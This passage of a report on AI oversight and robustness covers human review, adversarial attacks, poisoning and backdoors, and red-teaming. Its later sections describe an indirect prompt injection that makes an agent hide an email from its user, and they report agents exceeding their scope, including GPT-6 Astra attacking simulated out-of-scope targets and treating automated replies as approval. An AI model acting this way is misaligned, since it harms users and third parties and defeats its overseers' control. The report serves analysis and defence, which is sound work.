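2. The reviewer notices.
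3. The reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the model, and decides better than it did.
4. People therefore rely on the model appropriately, and outcomes improve.

The share of errors that get corrected shrinks at each step. In a hypothetical example, explanations reveal 80% of a model's errors, reviewers notice 70% of those, and they correct 70% of the ones they notice. Reviewers would then correct about 39% of all the errors, and they might also overrule some correct answers by mistake.

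### What people see when the model is wrong

Many explanations present evidence for the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model. Some workers also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the model's answer. If the model mistook a negative review for a positive one, the highlights marked the favourable phrases, so the worker saw evidence for the wrong answer.

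An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the evidence it shows is plainly irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, who read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The clinicians read two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

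About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

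The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be nothing or a modest benefit. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said her team had expected clinicians to notice the obviously wrong heat maps and stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

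This comes close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, because the researchers made the model worse and the clinicians kept following it. But the clinicians were answering a web survey with no patients at risk, and they saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn that something was wrong. A clinician who used the same model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in every patient over 80.

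Bansal and colleagues found similar results in their main study, which tested 1,626 people on three tasks: the two sets of reviews and logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. A bonus for high scores gave participants a reason to do better than the model. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and stated confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any task.

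The averages combine two opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the model's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people with explanations did better even when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and the researchers suspect that seeing clear mistakes led them to rely on the model less.

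### Automation bias

People tend to defer to automated systems and examine the evidence less closely themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to commission errors, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which experts also showed this bias, and in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. In one example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

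*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an output more often the harder it is to check independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than specialists do. A deployer therefore creates both conditions for over-reliance when it assigns review to its most junior staff and gives them only the model's own account of the case.

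Evidence from clinics is less alarming than evidence from studies with planted errors. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers tried to tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. They did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, so the comparison does not show what physicians would do with a bad assessment.

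### Overruling well

A reviewer who notices errors and has the authority to correct them can still make decisions worse. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer overrules a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *f*

When the model is right 90% of the time, review raises accuracy only if *h*, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, is more than nine times *f*, the share of right ones the reviewer rejects. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but rejects 10% of the right answers, review prevents 60 errors in 1,000 decisions and causes 90, so the number of right decisions falls from 900 to 870. Review still reduces total harm if following a wrong recommendation does more than 1.5 times the harm of rejecting a right one.

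Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well, where the deployer least needs the model.

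Judges in the United States have been able to overrule risk scores for years. Green reports that they frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He also notes that official data protection guidance in Britain and the European Union treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. But a high rate of overruling could come from a high *h* or a high *f*, and only a high *h* is a sign of good review.

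Lack of time also limits review. An analyst who has to clear 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, including opening the file.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

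| What the combination is compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

A supplier can truthfully advertise the first row, which compares assisted people with people alone, and leave out the second. Many studies that favour explanations make the same comparison. Bansal and colleagues list earlier experiments with explanations on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and low blood oxygen, and in every one the AI alone did better than the assisted people. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results.

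The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students. The measures also leave out reasons for keeping a person involved that are unrelated to average accuracy, such as legal responsibility. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

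Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone later asked the same question about generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But the AI generally outperformed people in decision tasks, so anything that led people to accept its answers more often would produce such gains, even if they got no better at spotting its errors. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They also warn that their agents may have misread studies, since the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

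*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more favourable result. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate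 than those working alone. The gains of 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 with the list were not statistically significant.

Some of that advantage may come from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Its step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80% of cases, against 75% for the plain ones and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis and 80.0% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning therefore did little to help them reject such errors. Radiologists shown the list accepted a wrong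 first suggestion far more often, even though doctors might expect a list to keep their minds open.

### Skill after long use

Human review also depends on the reviewer's own skill, which may weaken with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), they compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

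The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or workload may have affected the results. The association remained after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.69), but unrecorded differences could still have contributed to it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before to 27.2% after among experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. But Pedersen and colleagues tested the doctors after the software was removed, while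 the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. If the loss of skill is real but temporary, both results could be right. Reviewers who work with AI every day are in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

### How oversight can license a flawed system

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He therefore also argues that if an agency may use a doubtful algorithm as long as someone oversees it, but the overseer cannot catch its errors, the policy makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it.

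Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a written list of warnings and left judges free to disagree with the scores. Green argues that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the scores away from judges until the tool improved.

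He also argues that human oversight shifts blame for a system's failures from the managers and suppliers who chose and built it to the caseworker who approved the bad output, even though she had little power to prevent the failure. The managers and suppliers can still take credit for the system's successes. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that informed decisions about help for jobseekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

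Green supports this second criticism mainly with cases, so we don't know how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. His claim that people oversee algorithms badly also has exceptions. He cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors, and the bird pictures are another exception. These exceptions fit his proposal that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, produce evidence that the agency's particular form of oversight works, and win public approval.

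### Where explanations help

The experiments mostly tested explanations that describe the model, but an explanation is more useful if it directs the reviewer to something she can check. For example, a loan officer who reads that an unpaid debt lowered an applicant's score can open the credit file and see whether the debt belongs to someone else. Highlights on an X-ray don't give a clinician a separate fact to check in this way.

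Some deployers ask the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the model's. The model then can't influence the first opinion, and the reviewer gets regular practice, but most of the time the model would have saved is lost. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. All of them went through the stages in that order, so the study cannot separate the benefit of judging first from the benefit of a second look.

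Bansal and colleagues tested a form of selective display that showed evidence for the model's answer when its confidence was high and added evidence for the alternative when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with low-confidence answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer after rejecting the model's, and they got no extra warning when a high-confidence answer was wrong.

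Studies that report a benefit from explanations need their designs checked. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges that it tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, accepting more of it always improves accuracy.

Explanations are also useful before and after a decision. Developers can use them to find faults, as with the network that read the word "portable" on X-rays. An auditor who collected heat maps from hundreds of patients could notice a pattern that a clinician who saw only three would miss. A refused applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can dispute it with a receipt, and she has more time and motive to check than the loan officer did. These uses all require explanations that match what the model computed, but they don't depend on a busy reviewer noticing an error in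 a single case.

### Approval before an action and monitoring during it

A person can approve each action before it happens, as a loan officer does when signing off refusals. A person can also monitor a process and step in if it goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot or a bank employee does when watching the hourly refusal rate of an automatic lending system. Approval mainly exposes people to commission errors, because the system has already proposed an answer, while monitoring mainly exposes them to omission errors, because the process continues if they do nothing.

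Approval can work if the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the model, has enough time to examine it, and is at least about as skilled as the model on the cases where they disagree. She also needs to be able to refuse without penalty, which is doubtful if her manager counts refusals as delays. If there are too many cases for this, a deployer can require approval only for those with the most serious consequences or the least certain outputs. But selecting cases by uncertainty misses those where the model is wrong with high confidence, so a random sample of the rest also needs review.

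Monitoring can work only if a person can notice a failure, understand it and intervene before it does harm. The person also needs a signal independent of the system and a safe way to stop it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had many hours to act and still did not intervene. Stopping an automatic lender for an afternoon does little damage, but switching off an autopilot close to the ground may be worse than leaving it on. If an AI agent sends payments within seconds, monitoring cannot prevent a loss, so its deployer would need to require approval for payments. The deployer could rely on monitoring for drafts that someone can still delete.

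A deployer can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by mixing cases with known answers into their work, including some the model gets wrong, and recording how many of the wrong outputs and how many of the right ones they overrule. For a sepsis alarm, the hospital would run this test on past cases in a simulation, because a planted error on a live ward could harm a patient. The results give the *h* and *f* of the hospital's own staff, which can't be known from a policy that promises "a human is in the loop".

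## Testing whether a system withstands attack and changed conditions

A hospital that has measured how often its staff catch a sepsis alarm's mistakes also needs to know how many mistakes the alarm will make, and whether that number will rise when conditions change. A supplier's accuracy figure covers only part of this, because accuracy is the share of outputs that are right on a particular set of cases. Reliability is whether the system keeps working as required over a stated period, under the conditions its designers expected. An accurate alarm that loses its link to the laboratory every Sunday night is unreliable. Robustness is how well the system handles inputs that are hostile, noisy or new. A new batch of thermometers that read half a degree high tests the alarm's robustness, even though nobody is attacking it. Security is protection against people who want to make the system fail,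 take its data or use it without permission. Someone who copies the patient records without permission breaches the hospital's security even if no alert changes.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for attacks. It sorts them by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to put a system out of action, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. Attackers may also misuse generative AI by getting round the developer's built-in restrictions. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, which is rarely realistic but shows how much harm an attack could do. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. The taxonomy covers altered inputs, poisoned training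 data and prompt injection, but not distribution shift, which happens without an attacker.

### Four threats

In what Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, an attacker alters the input to a finished model so that the output is wrong, even though the input may look normal to a person. Finlayson and Kohane demonstrated this early on in medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), where both white-box and black-box attacks on classifiers from three clinical domains were highly successful. They also argued that people have unusual reasons to attack medical systems because money depends on the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues later found medical images significantly more vulnerable than everyday ones, according to a summary in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). They proposed, as one possible reason, that networks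 designed for everyday photographs may have more parameters than the medical task needs.

These were laboratory results. A clinic that wanted to defraud an insurer could submit another patient's scan, and a more robust classifier would not prevent that. The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe are also fairly crude. ID.me, a face-recognition service that American states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including some that used disguises or other people's pictures. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple edits rather than methods from the research literature. A bank that tests its identity checks only against sophisticated attacks may miss the simpler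 ones that fraudsters use.

Someone who can add or change training records can corrupt, or "poison", a model before anyone uses it. If poisoning degrades the whole model, ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal the damage. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because it changes the output for only a few chosen cases. If a poisoned lending model wrongly approves five applicants out of 10,000, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. In backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker planted. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

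AI agents face a further threat because they read material written by strangers. A language model receives both this material and its user's request as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a marketing email lead the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary to the user, so reviewing the agent's answers would not expose the attack.

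Distribution shift may affect the cases themselves, as when a hospital's patients are older than those the model was trained on, or the link between inputs and outcomes, as when lenders grant payment holidays and a missed payment no longer signals trouble. Retraining the model on recent data is the obvious remedy, but it gives attackers a chance to poison that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants, which operators retrain as the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who tampers with the readings during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack.

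### The worst case as a formula

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average error on past cases. To make a model robust to altered inputs, developers can minimise the average error after an attacker has done the most damage possible:

min over *θ* of E₍*x*, *y*₎ [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

For a model that reads chest scans, the terms are:

- *x* is a scan and *y* is the correct diagnosis.
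- *δ* is the attacker's change to the scan, and *S* is the set of permitted changes, such as every change that alters no pixel's brightness by more than 1%.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*.
- The inner maximum is the loss after the worst permitted change to that scan.
- E is the expected value, or average, over scans and diagnoses from the population that the developer has in mind.
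- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and the outer minimum means that training looks for the parameters with the lowest average worst-case loss.

If *S* contains only "no change", the formula reduces to ordinary training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) bases its training method on this formula. Its first step is to define the attacks precisely, which here means specifying *S*.

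Protecting a model against the worst case usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a hypothetical example, model A is wrong on 4% of ordinary scans and 30% of attacked ones, while model B is wrong on 7% of ordinary scans and 12% of attacked ones. B makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than one scan in seven has been attacked. Such a high share of attacks is implausible in a hospital but quite possible in a bank's fraud filter. The hospital might still prefer B if errors caused by attackers are much more harmful than other errors.

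The formula covers only the changes in *S*, so a model that withstands every 1% change in brightness may still fail on a rotated scan. It also averages over a fixed population, so a low value is no evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital with different patients. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) points out that no one can guarantee finding the worst change for a deep network, which is what the inner maximum requires. A tester who searches for damaging changes and finds an error rate of 12% has therefore shown only that the worst-case rate on those scans is at least 12%.

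### Adversarial training and certified bounds

Adversarial training applies the formula approximately. At each step, the software searches for permitted changes that raise the loss on some training images, adds the changed images to the training data with their correct labels, and adjusts the parameters. Stronger attacks in training make the model more resistant. Vassilev and colleagues note that the repeated search takes a lot of computation and that accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls. They also mention trade-offs between robustness and fairness. According to the 2019 survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

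A certified bound is a proof that no permitted change can alter a particular output. Such a proof is easy to obtain for a simple model. Suppose a scan's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each weight is 0.01 in size, and no pixel can change by more than 0.005. The score can then change by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5. No permitted change can therefore reverse the result for a scan that scores 0.8 above the cut-off, but some permitted change can reverse it for a scan that scores 0.3 above.

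Deep networks have no such simple sum. Formal verification uses logical and mathematical methods to prove limits on a network's outputs, but it takes a lot of computing, scales poorly and works only for certain kinds of network. Randomised smoothing can handle larger ones. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the network gives most often. If a share *p* of noisy copies (more than half) get that answer, no change smaller than

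*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it. Here *σ* is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the bound is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. On a scan of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, this covers a change of up to 0.0032 in every pixel at once.

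The software estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Smoothing also lowers accuracy and certifies only some of the test cases. A certified diagnosis can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that small changes will not alter it. A supplier that advertises "certified robustness" should therefore state the size and type of change covered, the share of cases certified, and how many of those answers were correct.

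Many defences have no proof behind them, and their developers test them against known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that bypassed 13 published defences with attacks designed for them. Dziemian and colleagues cite more recent work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. A buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt to it. A good score is weak evidence if they only replayed a fixed set of old attacks.

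### Stress tests on subgroups and new sites

Developers can use stress tests to find failures that occur without an attacker. They choose cases or conditions that are likely to cause trouble and report each result separately, because an overall average can hide a serious problem. For example, a model that is right for 96% of 9,700 patients and 70% of the other 300 has an overall accuracy of 95.2%. If those 300 patients all have a rare blood disorder, their doctors need to know that the model is right for only 70% of them.

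Results for small groups are unstable. If a developer tests 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. When one group's result is bad, the developer should collect more cases from that group before deciding what is wrong. The developer should also set limits before testing, for example that the model must detect at least 80% of sepsis cases in every age group, because it is tempting to call any result acceptable after seeing it.

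A developer with data from five hospitals can estimate how well a model will work at a new one by training it on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each hospital has been the test site. The lowest of the five results is a more cautious guide to a sixth hospital than the average. But the five may share equipment or record-keeping habits that the sixth does not have. A hospital can check whether the model works for its own patients with a silent trial, in which it runs the model for some months without showing staff the outputs, then compares them with what happened. A widely used sepsis model did much worse at new sites than its developer's figures suggested, and a silent trial could have revealed this before nurses relied on it.

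Testers can also simulate changed conditions. A bank can rerun last year's applications with unemployment at recession levels, delete a credit bureau's data from some files, or shift every income by 5%. These simulations show how the system's outputs would change, but not which applicants would have defaulted in a recession.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a bank draws 300 cases at random from those its system will meet, and the system handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

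(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a system with any higher rate would fail at least one of 300 tests more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

A 1% upper bound on the failure rate allows up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 applications. The bound applies only to the population as a whole. If 15 of the 300 cases came from applicants under 21, the upper bound for that group is about 18%.

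The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future cases. Attacks can break the second assumption because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a million makes the system fail, 300 random tests have about a 0.03% chance of including one. But an attacker can search for such an input and then use it repeatedly. The failure rate could then be close to 100% for the attacker's applications while staying at one in a million for ordinary customers.

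### Red-teaming

People therefore have to search for failures deliberately. These red-teamers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, government institutes or members of the public competing for prizes. Armed forces also have their own test offices. Red-teamers may attack a model alone, a product with its filters, tools and accounts, or a whole organisation, including the employees who approve outputs. A deployer learns more from testing the product than from testing the model alone, because attackers will target the product.

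OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found two flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them impossible to exploit. If they had stopped there, they would have honestly reported no exploitable flaw. After more analysis, they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time.

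A report that says "we found no serious vulnerabilities" is hard to interpret unless the testers also record where they looked and how thoroughly. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its lending agent has a serious flaw. If a two-day test would find such a flaw 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to 44%. If a two-month test would find it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%.

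AISI's test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network is a good example of what to record. The models were the attackers and the network was the target, but a bank could use the same headings when it tests its own agent. The details in the last column come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

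| What to record | Why it matters | AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | A result applies to one configuration | Safeguards against cyberattacks disabled |
| Attacker's starting access | More access makes success easier | Network access without login details; a mistake in the set-up gave the model a better position than AISI intended |
| Definition of success | A narrow goal can miss other harm | Administrative control of one part of the network |
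| Effort | More time or money may change the result | 12 attempts, all successful; median 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Conditions left out | They limit what the result shows about real use | No security staff to respond, no cloud services, some standard protections off |

A usable report also describes each failure well enough for the developer to reproduce it, ranks failures by severity, and states which ones the developer fixed and whether anyone tested the fixes. It needs a date because new models can make its results obsolete. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt on the same network, so an organisation that had tested its defences only with that model would have had a clean report that was outdated once the next model arrived. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

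### A public contest to hijack agents

Dziemian and colleagues organised a much larger exercise, with a prize fund of $40,000. They built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Contestants wrote hidden instructions to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing that action in its final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

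Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded more often when agents used tools (4.8%) than when they operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Scores on a demanding science test had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack, so a deployer cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack.

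If every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139 tries. In practice, the risk varied between scenarios. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. The share of scenarios with a successful attack is therefore worth reporting beside the success rate.

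The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus. A deployer that tests its agent only with attacks collected from weak models could easily overestimate how well the agent withstands attack.

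Contestants could see the conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and a few skilled contestants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode. Companies whose models were in the contest helped sponsor it, and some of their employees were co-authors, although contestants did not know which model they were attacking. For these reasons, the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that every model was vulnerable. The researchers recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the parts of the system that choose its actions, rather than relying on training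 alone.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do harm without outside interference. In July 2026, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents had live internet access, and some of their actions affected real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that no one had explicitly told the agents how they could use that access, which AISI said may have contributed to the actions.

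In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation that tested for similar behaviour without touching live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the task. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

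GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A deployer that requires an agent to ask before acting should therefore make sure that a person answers and that the software blocks the action until then.

OpenAI's own test, which measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, ranked the two newer models the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tasks and temptations differed. How much a 0% result shows also depends on the number of runs, since 30 clean runs would be compatible with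 a failure rate of nearly 10%. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so its figures describe the model's tendencies rather than how often the public product would attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or it might attack more freely because it expects no real harm. A bank that wants to give such an agent access to its payment system has two conflicting results, neither from a bank. It would need to test the agent with its own tools, instructions and approval steps, and limit the agent's access so that the bank could absorb the loss if the agent exceeded its instructions.

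## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

A bank can measure how often a lending agent exceeds its instructions, but it still has to decide how many failures to accept and who should bear the consequences. These are ethical decisions, and many organisations publish principles to guide them. But an auditor cannot check a principle such as "we treat customers fairly" until someone decides what it requires of a particular system and what will happen if the system falls short.

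### Five kinds of rule

Companies describe many different documents as their ethical standards for AI. The documents differ in who writes them and in what follows a breach.

| Kind of rule | Example | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | The OECD's call for AI that respects human rights | Criticism and damage to reputation |
| Law | The European Union's AI Act | Fines, orders to withdraw a system, sometimes lawsuits |
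| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
| Supervisory guidance | A banking supervisor's guidance on models | Critical findings, demands for repairs, closer supervision |
| Internal policy | A bank's rule that no model goes live without validation | A blocked launch or disciplinary action, if managers enforce the rule |

Standards, supervisory guidance and voluntary principles can all have legal consequences. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a supplier meets a legal duty if it follows a European standard that the Commission has recognised for that duty. Supervisory guidance usually isn't law, but a supervisor can cite a breach of it as evidence that a bank is failing in its legal duty to manage risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat it as deception when a company breaks a voluntary principle it has advertised.

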